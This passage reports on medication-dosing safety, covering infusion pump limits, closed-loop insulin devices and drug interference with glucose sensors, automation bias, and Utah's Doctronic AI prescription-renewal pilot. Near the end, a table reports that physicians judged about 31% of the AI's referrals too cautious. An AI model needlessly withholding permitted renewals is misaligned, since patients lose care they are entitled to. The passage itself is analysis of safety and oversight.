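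In *Develop and Validate Health IT Safety Measures*, Adelman, Thummala and colleagues extended their retract-and-reorder search, described earlier for wrong-patient orders, to doses. In one year at a large health system, it found 20,153 drug orders that a clinician had cancelled and soon re-entered for the same patient with a different dose. In interviews about similar events, 76.7% were errors, which suggests about 15,000 wrong-dose orders a year. The search counts the second order as a correction of the first, but in the San Francisco case the second order was the dangerous one.

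### Soft and hard limits on infusion pumps

Hospital infusion pumps check doses against a drug library, a list of drugs with their standard concentrations and dose limits. If a nurse programs a dose above a soft limit, the pump gives a warning that the nurse can override. If the dose is above a hard limit, the pump blocks it.

*Smart pumps improve medication safety but increase alert burden in neonatal care* reports how staff responded to these limits from 2014 to 2016:

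| Limit | Alerts | Overridden | Cancelled or reprogrammed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft limit, dose too high | 10,168 | 8,075 (79%) | 2,093 (21%) |
| Soft limit, dose too low | 5,358 | 3,500 (65%) | 1,858 (35%) |
| Hard limit, dose too high | 160 | 0 | 160 |
| Hard limit, dose too low | 34 | 0 | 34 |

Some babies need unusual doses, so overriding a soft limit is sometimes right. The figures don't show how many of the 8,075 high doses caused harm. But a nurse who overrides four out of five warnings may start overriding them without reading them, as the resident in San Francisco did.

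The hard limits blocked some extreme doses, up to 29 times the maximum. The researchers reviewed 20 of the 160 blocked attempts and found that 15 were real discrepancies, a positive predictive value of 75%. In the other five, nurses may have been running the pump fast to fill the tubing with fluid. The 75% is far better than the value for most of the checks in earlier sections, but with only 20 cases the true value could be from about 50% to 90%.

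Hard limits can be this accurate because hospitals set them well above normal doses, but this also means they miss smaller errors. Suppose a drug's usual range is 10 to 30 µg/kg/h, with a soft limit at 30 and a hard limit at 50. If a patient needs 10, the pump will block a tenfold error but accept a fivefold one, and a doubled dose won't trigger even the soft limit.

A hospital can test its dose limits before using them on patients. In *Dose error reduction software in medication safety risk management*, researchers programmed pumps for two imaginary newborns, weighing 1 kg and 3.5 kg. They entered correct rates, rates that were 2, 5 and 10 times too high, and rates swapped between drugs. They based these mistakes on real error reports from the unit.

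### An adult limit on an infant's pump

A hospital usually sets different limits for different groups of patients. In 2005, PSQH, a patient safety magazine, described a system that let a hospital create up to 10 profiles, such as one for general wards and one for adult intensive care. The clinician chose a profile, and the pump used that profile's limits.

Suppose a 4 kg infant in pain should get 0.08 mg of morphine an hour, and a nurse misplaces the decimal point and enters 0.8. With plausible limits, the result depends on the profile:

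| Profile | Hard limit for morphine | What the pump does with 0.8 mg/h |
|---|---|---|
| Adult ward | 10 mg/h | Runs the infusion without a warning |
| Infants | 0.05 mg/kg/h, or 0.2 mg/h for this infant | Blocks it |

A dose of 0.8 mg an hour is low for an adult but ten times what was intended for the infant, and it could kill the baby by stopping its breathing. The adult limit works as designed, but the pump cannot detect that its patient is an infant.

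Hospital Prescriber's Letter's *Safe Use of Smart Pumps* gives a similar example, in which a nurse picks the right drug from the intensive care library for a patient on an ordinary ward. It also warns that a pump may not detect that someone has selected dobutamine instead of dopamine. ECRI's *ISMP Issues Revised and Expanded Guidelines* reports that when the Institute for Safe Medication Practices revised its pump guidelines, one of its directors said staff had often made errors because it was easy to pick the wrong library entry or override serious alerts.

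Limits per kilogram scale with the patient's size, but they work only if the weight entered in the pump is correct. In the dopamine example, 44 kg is entered for a 20 kg child. The pump accepts a rate of 5 µg/kg/min because it is within the limits, but the child gets 11 µg/kg/min. A pump can catch this error only if it also checks the weight against the child's age or an earlier weight, or has a separate limit on the total dose.

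### Programming pumps from the record

Many hospitals now link their pumps to the electronic record so that nurses don't have to type in the dose. This is called automatic programming:

1. The nurse scans the patient's wristband, the bag of medicine and the pump.
2. The record system finds the order and sends the drug, dose, concentration and rate to the pump.
3. The pump checks the dose against its drug library.
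4. The nurse compares the screen with the order and starts the infusion.
5. The pump reports back to the record what it has given.

Infusion pump integration prevents errors that dose limits miss. According to ECRI's *What Is Infusion Pump Integration, and Which Models Offer It?*, these include choosing the wrong drug and entering a harmful dose that doesn't trigger an alert. In the morphine example, the pump would receive the correct 0.08 from the order, so the nurse could not type 0.8 instead.

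*Beyond Human Error*, a 2026 overview of medication safety in intensive care, cites a 2025 review in which linking pumps to records reduced administration errors by 15.4% to 54.8%. *Smart Pump Interoperability in a Pediatric Hospital* (VanHorn, 2024) also reports fewer infusion errors and fewer overrides of high-risk alerts.

The evidence is weaker than these numbers suggest. *Artificial Intelligence-Supported Evidence Synthesis* (Sanchez-Piedra, Heyerdahl-Viau and colleagues, 2026) found only five suitable studies and rated all of them at serious risk of bias. Each compared the same hospitals before and after the change, without a control group. Hospitals that install such a system often retrain staff and rewrite their drug libraries at the same time, and either could reduce errors. Still, automatic programming removes a step in which people make typing mistakes, so at least part of the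 reduction is probably due to the system.

Some newer studies count alerts instead of errors. According to its abstract, IVTeam's *Integration of smart infusion pumps with electronic medical records* found significantly fewer safety alerts after six Texas hospitals connected their pumps to patient records, using data from 2021 to 2024. Nurses also needed fewer steps to start an infusion. A drop in alerts is good if it means fewer typing errors, but it doesn't show that the orders were right.

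A related measure is the "good catch", an alert that leads the nurse to reprogram the pump. Souza, Mourad and colleagues (2026), who all work for the pump maker Baxter, used it in *Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps*, a study of 13.7 million infusions at 90 institutions. Good catches are easy to count because the pump logs every one, but the log doesn't show whether the dose first entered would have harmed the patient. If automatic programming works, good catches should also become rarer, because there would be fewer mistakes to catch.

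The link helps only when staff use it. The University of Kentucky's *UK ITS and UK HealthCare complete new IV pump integration* reports that the university's hospitals program 90% of drugs automatically and use the pumps' safety limits in 95% of cases. *Beyond Human Error* warns that staff may bypass the new process if it is slower than typing. *Pump Up Safety With Smart Pumps*, from Hospital Pharmacist's Letter, lists other remaining problems, including wrong bar-code scans and unclear warnings.

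Automatic programming also can't correct a wrong order. If the record says that the 20 kg child weighs 44 kg, the pump will get the wrong rate every time. A nurse who had to type in the weight might have looked at the child and noticed the error. Hospitals can still give nurses a chance to catch it by having the pump show the weight in large type and asking the nurse to confirm it before the first dose.

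### Dosing software and AI in hospitals

Some dosing software corrects its estimates with measurements from the patient. Hospitals use it for drugs such as vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys. The software first assumes that the patient clears the drug as fast as similar patients do on average, then adjusts that estimate when the laboratory measures the drug's level in the patient's blood. This can reveal that a patient clears the drug unusually slowly, which a dose based only on weight would not account for.

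A blood sample from the wrong patient can also lead the software to recommend the wrong dose. Suppose a patient gets vancomycin continuously at 80 mg an hour and has a steady level of 20 mg/L. Dividing the rate by the level gives a clearance of 4 L/h. If the laboratory receives someone else's blood with a level of 10 mg/L, the estimate doubles to 8 L/h, and the software may recommend up to twice the dose. Good software would raise its estimate by less, because it weighs the new result against what is normal for such patients.

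AI inside infusion pumps is still mostly a proposal. *Theoretical applications of artificial intelligence in smart infusion pump technology*, an expert panel's report from March 2026, discusses what it might do and points out that today's pumps rely on the user to enter the infusion correctly and connect the right patient. An AI model in the pump would rely on the user for the same information unless it had another source.

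An AI agent can affect an infusion pump without being inside it. If the agent places an order and the record sends it to the pump, a wrong weight or unit can reach the patient without anyone retyping it. The rule-based checker in Ghafouri's test missed most of the wrong units. A checker should therefore convert every order to the total amount of drug before comparing it with a hard limit for the patient's age group. For the boy in San Francisco, it would have compared 6,176 mg with the limit rather than the familiar 160.

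## Devices that measure and dose without a person in between

With most hospital pumps, a clinician orders the dose and a nurse starts the infusion. A closed-loop device measures and doses every few minutes without either step.

These devices are most commonly used to deliver insulin automatically to people with type 1 diabetes, whose bodies make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose (sugar). Too little insulin leads within hours to ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Too much can push glucose so low that the person becomes confused, has a seizure or dies.

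One cycle works like this:

1. A sensor filament under the skin measures glucose, typically every five minutes.
2. Software predicts where glucose is heading over the next half hour or so.
3. A dose rule turns the reading and the prediction into an amount of insulin.
4. A pump pushes that amount through a thin tube under the skin.
5. The insulin begins to work after about 15 minutes, has its strongest effect after an hour or more, and keeps working for several hours.

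Medtronic's MiniMed 780G adjusts insulin based on its sensor's readings and can suspend delivery when the readings are low or falling toward that level, according to Innolitics' *MiniMed 780G System*.

Sensing and dosing are both slow in this loop. The sensor measures glucose in the fluid between cells, which usually lags 5 to 15 minutes behind blood glucose, according to *Continuous Glucose Monitoring for Metabolic Phenotyping and Precision Nutrition*. If blood glucose is falling by 2 mg/dL a minute, a perfectly working sensor will read 10 to 30 mg/dL too high. The pump can't remove insulin it has already given.

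### From a false reading to low glucose

The basic rule for bringing down high glucose is:

dose = (reading − target) / correction factor

The correction factor is how far one unit of insulin lowers a person's glucose. Suppose the target is 110 mg/dL and the factor is 50. The person's true glucose is 120, so the right dose is 0.2 units. But the sensor reads 170, and the device gives (170 − 110) / 50 = 1.2 units. That is enough to lower glucose from 120 to about 60 mg/dL, where many people feel shaky and some become confused.

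The correction factor cancels out of this result. The dose lowers glucose by the reading minus the target, whatever the factor is, so:

final glucose = true glucose − (reading − target) = target − sensor error

A reading that is 50 too high therefore leaves the person 50 below target, if they eat nothing and the factor is right for them.

The device also has to account for insulin it has already given. If the sensor kept reading 170 and the pump gave 1.2 units every five minutes, the person would get 14.4 units in an hour. To prevent this, pumps keep a running estimate of active insulin, which is insulin delivered but not yet in effect, and subtract it from the next dose.

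This stops the doses from piling up but does not correct the error. Once true glucose has fallen to 60, a sensor that is still 50 too high will read 110, which is on target. The low-glucose safeguard fails for the same reason. A pump that suspends insulin at a reading of 70 would not do so until true glucose had fallen to 20.

Commercial systems are more cautious than the bare formula. Control-IQ, the software in Tandem's pumps, gives an automatic correction only if it predicts a reading above 180. It then gives only 60% of the calculated dose, at most once an hour. It would not have given a correction dose at a steady reading of 170, though it can raise the background rate of insulin. These limits reduce and slow the harm from a brief error, but a large or lasting error can still cause an overdose.

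### Drugs that raise the reading

Some common drugs cause errors of this size or larger. In many sensors, an enzyme reacts with glucose to make hydrogen peroxide, which releases electrons when the sensor applies a voltage. The sensor converts the resulting current into a glucose value. Other substances that give up electrons easily can add to the current.

Hydroxyurea, a drug for sickle cell disease and some cancers, is one of the drugs that interfere most with continuous glucose monitors. *American Diabetes Association Acknowledges the “Hydroxyurea Effect on Continuous Glucose Monitoring”*, from Cincinnati Children's, describes a mother who noticed that her child's readings jumped every day after a dose of hydroxyurea and aspirin. The child's pancreas had been removed and its insulin-making cells moved to the liver, and many patients take hydroxyurea after this operation to prevent clots.

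Her observation prompted the hospital to compare sensor readings with fingerstick tests. *Inaccurate Glucose Sensor Values After Hydroxyurea Administration* (Tellez, Hornung and colleagues, 2021) reported that Dexcom G6 sensors read an average of 4.2 mmol/L (about 76 mg/dL) too high between half an hour and two hours after a dose. By the formula above, the insulin given for an error that size would lower a person's glucose from a target of 110 mg/dL to 34. The largest error was 13 mmol/L (about 234 mg/dL), and the insulin dose calculated from it would be more than enough to bring glucose to zero. Aspirin had no such effect on the G6.

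Hydroxyurea interferes with some glucose sensors but can leave others unaffected. Medical Dialogues' *Hydroxyurea interferes with CGM reading in type 1 diabetes patient* reports a case in which a Dexcom sensor read 254 mg/dL while a FreeStyle Libre on the same patient read 128 mg/dL. Georgiana's *Choosing a Continuous Glucose Monitor After TPIAT* describes a later comparison in seven young patients. In the nine hours after a dose, 77.9% of Dexcom readings were clinically acceptable, compared with 98.3% of Libre readings. The group was small, but the 560 paired measurements agree with the earlier findings.

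Medtronic's *URGENT MEDICAL DEVICE CORRECTION* reports that only 0.033% (about 1 in 3,000) of people with type 1 diabetes who use a sensor take hydroxyurea. Acetaminophen is a more common problem because it is in many cold and fever medicines. Its effect on sensor readings depends on the sensor, the dose and how the drug is taken.

*Interference of Intravenous Acetaminophen with Continuous Glucose Monitoring System* (Matsuyama, Meiri and colleagues, 2025) describes a seven-year-old boy who wore a MiniMed 780G insulin pump in hospital after an appendix operation. He received intravenous acetaminophen every six hours. An hour after the first dose, his blood glucose was 95 mg/dL, but his Guardian 4 sensor read 171. An insulin dose calculated to bring 171 down to his target of 120 would have lowered his actual glucose to 44.

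The staff had switched the pump to manual mode, so it did not respond to the false readings. They switched it back to automatic mode each time the error had faded, and the patient's glucose never fell dangerously low. Over six doses, the error peaked about 29 minutes after the drug, at an estimated 55 to 114 mg/dL, and it tended to be larger when his true glucose was lower. Matsuyama and colleagues calculated these peaks by assuming that blood glucose changed at a steady rate between fingersticks.

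Acetaminophen taken by mouth has caused much smaller errors. Matsuyama and colleagues cite studies in which a 1 g dose raised readings by 30 mg/dL on an older Dexcom sensor, the G4, but by only about 3 mg/dL on the G6. *Monitoring of Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes* attributes the improvement to a blocker that Dexcom added to the G6, and warns that intravenous acetaminophen may still get past it.

The manufacturers deal with these drugs mainly through written warnings:

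| Source | Hydroxyurea | Acetaminophen |
|---|---|---|
| Dexcom's *Interfering substances and risks*, for the G6 and G7 | Do not base treatment on the readings | Readings usable at up to 1 g every 6 hours |
| Medtronic's *Simplera Sync Sensor User Guide* | Do not use the sensor | Ask a professional before basing treatment on readings |
| Tandem Diabetes Care's *Avoid Hydroxyurea Use with Control-IQ Technology* (2023) | Do not use the automatic mode | Not covered |

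A warning works only if the user reads it and knows what is in their medicine. The pump normally has no access to the user's medication list. A hospital's record system does, so it could alert staff to switch the pump to manual mode whenever someone orders acetaminophen for a patient whose sensor the drug affects. At home, the pump's app could prompt the user to enter any new medicines when they start a new sensor.

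Other interfering substances may not have been found yet. Jensch, Setford and colleagues (2025) point out in *Dynamic Interference Testing* that regulators require less interference testing for these sensors than for fingerstick meters. They tested 68 substances on Libre 2 and Dexcom G6 sensors in a laboratory channel and found 17 that shifted the readings of at least one model by 10% or more. Hydroxyurea and acetaminophen more than doubled the G6's readings. Neither affected the Libre 2, but vitamin C raised its readings by up to 48%.

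The test included concentrations far higher than the body would reach, so not all 17 will matter to patients. Some of the researchers work for a company that makes fingerstick meters, which compete with the sensors. Still, their main recommendation, to test sensors for interference before connecting them to pumps, makes sense despite this conflict of interest.

### False lows and interrupted insulin

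Sensors can also read too low. When someone sleeps on the arm with the sensor, the pressure squeezes fluid and blood out of the tissue, and the reading may drop sharply until the person turns over. A closed loop responds by reducing or suspending insulin, which is harmless for a few minutes but raises glucose if it lasts for hours.

A manufacturing fault can make a sensor misread for longer. In November 2025, Abbott (2025) warned that about 3 million FreeStyle Libre 3 and 3 Plus sensors in the US, all from one production line, might give false low readings. The company had received reports of 736 severe events worldwide, 57 of them in the US, and seven deaths, all outside the US. The FDA warned that such readings might lead people to eat too much sugar or skip insulin. KSAT's *Recall issued for certain glucose sensors due to potentially inaccurate readings* (2026) reports that serious injuries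 had risen to 860 by 7 January 2026.

*FreeStyle Libre 3 sensors recalled due to risk of incorrect high glucose* (epocrates, 2024) describes an earlier recall for the opposite fault, falsely high readings, which had led to two reported injuries. The two recalls involved different numbers of sensors, so their totals can't show whether falsely high or falsely low readings are more dangerous. These reports also include people who dosed themselves by hand, so they don't measure the risk of closed loops.

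The pump can fail even when the sensor is right. In 2026 Insulet announced that some Omnipod pumps, from lots totaling about 7 million, might have a small tear in the tube just above the skin. Insulin can leak from the tear, and the company knew of 24 serious events. A leak also makes the pump's estimate of active insulin too high, because the pump counts insulin that never entered the body. It may then deliver less insulin when the person needs more.

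A safeguard can also cause harm. Some Tandem Mobi insulin pumps raised an alarm for an occlusion, a blockage in the tube, when nothing was blocked. They then suspended insulin until the user acknowledged the alarm and restarted delivery. Tandem had reported 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths by 28 October 2026, according to Newsroom America's *FDA* (2026).

An insulin pump should stop for a real blockage, since insulin can build up behind it and arrive all at once when it clears. But a person who sleeps through a false alarm gets no insulin until morning. Each false alarm automatically stopped the insulin, whereas a false warning on a doctor's screen would only have annoyed people.

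### A loop cannot recognise its wearer

The loop of sensor and pump has no independent way to identify the person it is attached to. Medtronic's Simplera Sync sensor pairs with a pump using a serial number and a code, and the two devices encrypt and authenticate their messages. These steps confirm which sensor the readings come from, but not who is wearing it.

Suppose a father and his young daughter both have diabetes and use the same model of pump. His correction factor is 50 and hers is 150, because one unit of insulin lowers a small child's glucose much further. If she puts on his pump by mistake and her sensor correctly reads 170, the pump will calculate 1.2 units instead of the 0.4 she needs. That dose could lower her glucose by 180 mg/dL, which is more than her entire reading of 170.

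A parent who copies the serial number and code from the wrong box could also pair one child's pump with a sibling's sensor across the room, since the sensor's signal reaches at least 20 feet. The first child would then get insulin whenever the sibling ate. Software might detect that the readings don't respond to insulin as expected, but a leaking tube can cause much the same pattern.

Such swaps are probably rare, because people wear these devices for days and usually recognise their own. Families with two users could reduce the risk by using cases in different colours or displaying each user's name on the pump's screen.

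The loop can't detect what kind of patient is wearing it either. Medtronic tells people not to use the Simplera Sync if they are pregnant or critically ill, because it hasn't studied the sensor in those groups. The sensor will still send readings to the pump if the wearer becomes pregnant or goes into intensive care.

### What closed loops achieve in trials

People who dose insulin by hand also make mistakes, and on average closed loops do better. *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes* (Brown, Kovatchev and colleagues, 2019) compared Control-IQ, a closed-loop system, with an ordinary pump and sensor in 168 people. The share of time with glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL rose from 61% to 71% with Control-IQ and stayed at 59% in the other group. The adjusted difference was 11 percentage points, or about 2.6 hours a day.

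Time below 70 also fell slightly, so the improvement did not come from accepting more lows. Both groups had sensors, so the automation itself made the difference. Nobody in either group had a severe low, but one person in the closed-loop group developed ketoacidosis.

Most of these systems are hybrids, in which the user still enters the carbohydrates in each meal. The iLet, or bionic pancreas, needs only the user's weight to start, learns the rest from glucose readings, and accepts a rough description of each meal. *Multicenter, Randomized Trial of a Bionic Pancreas in Type 1 Diabetes* (2022), which had 326 participants, reported that average glycated haemoglobin, a measure of glucose over several months, fell from 7.9% to 7.3% in 13 weeks with the device and stayed at 7.7% with usual care. Having fewer settings reduces the chances of entering a wrong one, but the starting weight still has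 to be correct.

Fully automatic insulin systems need no information about meals. *Fully automated closed-loop insulin delivery in adults with type 2 diabetes* (Daly, Boughton and colleagues, 2023) tested such a system in 26 adults with type 2 diabetes, in which the body still makes some insulin. Their glucose was in the target range 66% of the time with the system and 32% of the time with their usual insulin. Insulin delivery is harder to automate fully in type 1 diabetes, because insulin given after glucose has started to rise works too late to prevent the peak after a meal.

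These benefits are large enough that most people with type 1 diabetes are probably safer with a closed loop than without one. But trials of this size can't measure rare failures. If 1 person in 3,000 takes hydroxyurea, a trial with 168 participants would most likely include nobody who does.

### Closed loops in the operating theatre

Devices can also control anaesthesia or blood pressure. An anaesthesia device reads the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the forehead, estimates how deeply the patient is unconscious and adjusts the dose. This can correct some of the dosing errors described earlier for obese patients, because the device can give the drug more slowly when the signal shows the patient is too deeply unconscious.

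But the signal can also be wrong. FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) lists movement, other drugs and the electric tools surgeons use to stop bleeding among the things that can disturb it.

An anaesthetist is in the room and can compare the device's reading with the patient's pulse, breathing and blood pressure, and take over within seconds. A person asleep at home with an insulin pump may have nobody to do this.

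A closed loop can also hide the signs that an anaesthetist would look for. Suppose a patient is bleeding internally while a device keeps their blood pressure at a set level. Normally the pressure would fall and set off an alarm. Instead, the device gives more and more of the drug that raises it, so the pressure looks normal until the drug is no longer enough. The FDA therefore recommends that such devices display current and past doses, with alarms where necessary.

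Two dosing loops on one patient can hide each other's errors. If electrical interference makes the patient appear too lightly anaesthetised, the loop controlling anaesthesia gives more anaesthetic, which lowers blood pressure. The loop controlling blood pressure then raises it back to normal, removing a sign of the overdose. The FDA recommends that manufacturers study how loops affect each other before anyone uses them together.

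### The standard and the FDA's guidance

The main international standard for closed-loop controllers is IEC 60601-1-10, published by the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). It sets requirements for how manufacturers analyse, design and test these controllers, including adaptive controllers and neural networks (IEC, 2007). An edition with amendments from 2020 has replaced the one listed by IEC (2013).

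The FDA's guidance, which builds on this standard, recommends that manufacturers consider hazards from the patient, the device and the user, and test the device under the worst conditions they can foresee. The guidance is not binding, but manufacturers that want approval have good reason to follow it. A sensor that is accurate enough for a person to read may not be accurate enough to control a pump. A dosing table that worked in a study with hourly changes may give different results in a device that applies it every five minutes.

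Both documents deal with how closely a device holds its target, including how far it overshoots and how far from the target it settles. In the example with the 50 mg/dL error, the device's log would record glucose settling exactly at its target of 110 mg/dL while true glucose was 60. A useful test therefore has to compare the device with an independent blood measurement and include the drugs its users are likely to take.

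The guidance makes no recommendations specific to machine learning. It calls for manufacturers to describe the model and its training, and explain how the patients in the data represent the people who will use the device.

### Limits, cross-checks and alarms

The guidance also lists safety features that manufacturers should consider, including limits on the total drug delivered, the delivery rate, and how fast that rate can change. The total includes drug to which the body has not yet responded, much like active insulin. As with the hard limits on hospital pumps, a maximum prevents extreme doses but not smaller errors.

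A plausibility check rejects impossible readings, such as a jump of 100 mg/dL in five minutes. It would probably have missed the boy's false readings after acetaminophen. An error that grows to between 55 and 114 mg/dL in 29 minutes rises by about 2 to 4 mg/dL a minute, and real glucose can rise that fast after a sugary drink.

A second sensor can reveal such an error if it works differently from the first. Two Dexcom G6 sensors would both read high after hydroxyurea, while a Dexcom and a Libre would disagree. Even different models can share a weakness. Jensch and colleagues found that the drug N-acetyl-cysteine raised the readings of both. A disagreement doesn't show which sensor is right, but the device can stop automatic corrections and prompt the user for a fingerstick. Wearing two sensors costs more, and ordinary differences between them would cause false alarms, so this makes the most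 sense in hospital or for people with a known risk.

The safeguards cover different failures:

| Safeguard | Reading stays 50 too high | Reading rises after acetaminophen | Insulin leaks onto the skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active-insulin limit | Prevents repeated doses, but glucose still settles too low | Reduces the overdose | Can delay insulin that the person needs |
| Plausibility check | Misses it | Probably misses it | Misses it |
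| Second sensor of a different type | Catches it | Catches it | Misses it |
| Fingerstick | Catches it | Catches it if done in time | Confirms that glucose is high |
| Alarm when maximum dosing doesn't work | Misses it | Misses it | Can catch it |

A fingerstick is the best general check, but meters fail too. Trividia's TRUE METRIX meters show the same error code for a faulty test strip and for glucose above 600 mg/dL, which is an emergency. A user may assume the strip is bad and do nothing. By January 2026 the company had reported 114 serious injuries and one death, according to North Channel Star's *FDA warns risks of using TRUE METRIX blood glucose monitoring system* (2026). In October 2026 Newsroom America reported a correction for another meter, a Nova Biomedical hospital model whose software could link glucose results to the wrong patient.

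### A safe fallback

When a device detects a fault that it can't resolve, it needs a fallback mode, a simpler way of operating until someone fixes the problem. The safest one depends on the drug and on how soon a person can respond:

- If an insulin pump loses its sensor, it can return to a preset background rate. Stopping insulin altogether is safer for a short time if glucose may be low, but dangerous overnight.
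- If an anaesthesia device stops the drug, the patient may wake during surgery. It can hold the last safe rate while the anaesthetist takes over.
- If a device abruptly stops a drug that supports blood pressure, the pressure may collapse within minutes, so it also needs to keep the drug running and call for help at once.

The FDA advises manufacturers to allow for the time a user needs to react. Insulin pump manufacturers should assume that the user may be asleep. A pump that detects a possible blockage could sound a louder alarm, alert a relative's phone and, if the tube seems clear, cautiously test whether it can resume.

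Phone alerts can fail when the fault that stops a device also cuts its connection to the phone. Fierce Biotech's *Tandem Diabetes issues software device correction for insulin pump malfunction* describes a software fault in more than 17,700 Tandem Mobi pumps that could stop insulin delivery and disconnect the pump from both the sensor and the phone app. The pump therefore needs its own alarm that works without the main software, and the phone app should warn the user when it loses contact with the pump.

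Returning to automatic mode is also risky. If the user injects three units with an insulin pen while the pump is not working, and the pump restarts without counting them, its estimate of active insulin will be three units too low. At a correction factor of 50 mg/dL per unit, the uncounted insulin is enough to lower glucose by another 150 mg/dL. The FDA recommends that the device prompt the user to enter any treatment given in the meantime before it starts dosing again.

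## Review by clinicians and its gradual removal

Except in closed-loop systems, most medical AI still sends its output to a person before anyone acts on it. That person can catch a contextual error only if they have information the system lacks, have time to use it, and can stop the action. The nurse in the San Francisco overdose could have refused to give the tablets, but she had no quick way to confirm her doubts.

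A reviewer who has only the information the system had can still catch faulty reasoning, such as the choice of a drug that doesn't suit the diagnosis on the screen. If the decisive fact is missing from the screen, the reviewer will probably make the same mistake as the system.

### A false diabetes diagnosis in London

*UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses* (Nolan, 2025) describes an error that one reviewer let through and a second person caught. A healthy London man in his mid-twenties received an invitation to a diabetic eye screening, although he had never had diabetes. His record contained a summary from Annie, an AI tool made by Anima Health that helps doctors' practices process incoming documents.

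The man had recently gone to hospital with severe tonsillitis, but the summary omitted this and listed chest pain, probable angina, type 2 diabetes and several drugs with their doses. It gave the source as a "Health Hospital" in "Health City". That looks like sample text, but Nolan's report doesn't establish where the false details came from.

An NHS representative said a staff member had spotted the mistake and worked on a corrected version, but got distracted and saved the original. The representative called this a one-off human error. Another NHS employee told Nolan that such errors are fairly inevitable when an AI system produces inaccurate summaries. Both may be right, because the staff member made a mistake, but the software also let them file a draft they had already found to be wrong. The software could have discarded the draft once they began to edit it, or required them to confirm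 each new diagnosis. Checking the address against a list of real hospitals would also have stopped this summary.

The day after he opened the letter, the man had a routine blood test, and the nurse questioned the diagnosis. The nurse could ask him about it, he said he wasn't diabetic, and together they found the AI summary. They caught the error partly by luck, because he already had the appointment and knew his own history. Any dosing program that read the record before then would have found a patient listed as diabetic and on regular medication.

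*AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, an article in *The Next Web*, describes a similar weakness in AI tools that write up consultations. Their notes are fluent and plausible, so busy clinicians who only glance at them miss errors. A watchdog warned that these errors may stay in the record if the patient doesn't notice them.

### Automation bias

Reviewers sometimes have all the information they need and still accept a machine's wrong advice, which researchers call automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from an AI system, and 12 of the suggestions were deliberately wrong.

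| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the wrongly labelled images right, although the images themselves contained the evidence against the suggested label.

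A randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues (2025), *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, found a smaller effect with written cases. Forty-four physicians in Pakistan who had taken a course on using AI diagnosed six cases with advice from ChatGPT. One group got correct advice throughout, and the other got advice with errors planted in three cases. The first group scored about 85% and the second about 73%. Because correct advice helped the first group, the gap doesn't show how much worse the second group did than it would have done with no advice.

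Both studies planted far more errors than a good system would make. A reviewer who has agreed with the last 200 recommendations has less reason to look closely at the next one, so deference could be worse in practice. To counter this, reviewers could record a decision before seeing the AI's, which is somewhat like making clinicians re-enter a patient's identifiers before placing an order. Recording a decision first takes nearly as long as doing the job without AI, so it may be practical only for a sample of cases.

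### How Doctronic renews a prescription

Utah is now testing how far a state can reduce human review. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily waive state rules so that companies can try out AI products. In January 2026, it launched a pilot in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for chronic conditions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the process:

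1. The patient creates an account and proves their identity through a verification company.
2. The patient photographs the pill bottle or an old label, and the software matches the name on it to the verified identity.
3. The software queries Surescripts, a national network of pharmacy records, for a more recent prescription. If the dose or schedule has changed, a physician takes over.
4. The AI asks about the patient's condition, side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent medical events and laboratory tests.
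5. It either approves a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a physician.

Patients upload an identity document and a selfie, according to Healthesystems' *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Pilot* (2026). This process makes some wrong-patient errors less likely than in a clinic, because the patient starts the request and no doctor is switching between records. The bottle check is weaker, because a father and son with the same name could pass it with each other's pills. The pharmacy query might reveal the mistake if it also uses the birth date.

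The system can renew about 190 drugs. The office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) says the list excludes controlled substances, injections, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* (Becker's Hospital Review) says drugs for ADHD and pain management are also excluded, but the system can renew ibuprofen, naproxen and acetaminophen, so the pain exclusion presumably refers to opioids.

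The memorandum acknowledges that pharmacy records show which drugs a patient has collected but don't reliably show recent kidney results, blood pressure, a new pregnancy, or a hospital's decision to stop a drug whose prescription is still active. It also acknowledges that these facts matter most in chronic disease, which is what the pilot treats. The AI can ask about them, but patients may not know the answers. As a person quoted in Drug Topics (2026) notes, a pharmacist can measure a patient's blood pressure before renewing lisinopril, but Doctronic's AI can't.

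The office considered requiring Doctronic to obtain the patient's health record or hold a free video visit before any renewal. It instead recommended that the company encourage patients to choose one of these. One reason was access, since about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. Another was that the list already excluded the drugs for which a full record would matter most.

The second reason is unconvincing, because the memorandum itself proposes laboratory tests for drugs still on the list. For the blood thinner apixaban, for example, it proposes a first renewal of only 30 days, questions about bleeding, and a physician's visit at about 90 days to check kidney function. For chlorthalidone, a diuretic, it proposes a blood test within 30 days of the first refill. It also recommends removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, from the list.

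### What the agreement rate can't show

In the pilot's first phase, a physician reviews every renewal before it reaches a pharmacy. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives the results from the first five months:

| AI's decision | Physician's view | Share of all requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew (72%) | Agreed (91% of these) | about 66% |
| Renew | Wanted more information (9%) | about 6% |
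| Pass to a physician (28%) | Agreed (69% of these) | about 19% |
| Pass to a physician | Thought the AI too cautious (31%) | about 9% |

The physicians judged the renewals from the information the AI had gathered. Suppose a man takes metformin for diabetes, and a blood test last week showed that his kidneys are failing, but nobody has told him yet. He tells the AI that he feels fine. The name on his bottle matches his, and the pharmacy network shows a valid prescription, so the AI recommends renewal. The physician reads the same information and agrees, although the drug could now harm the patient.

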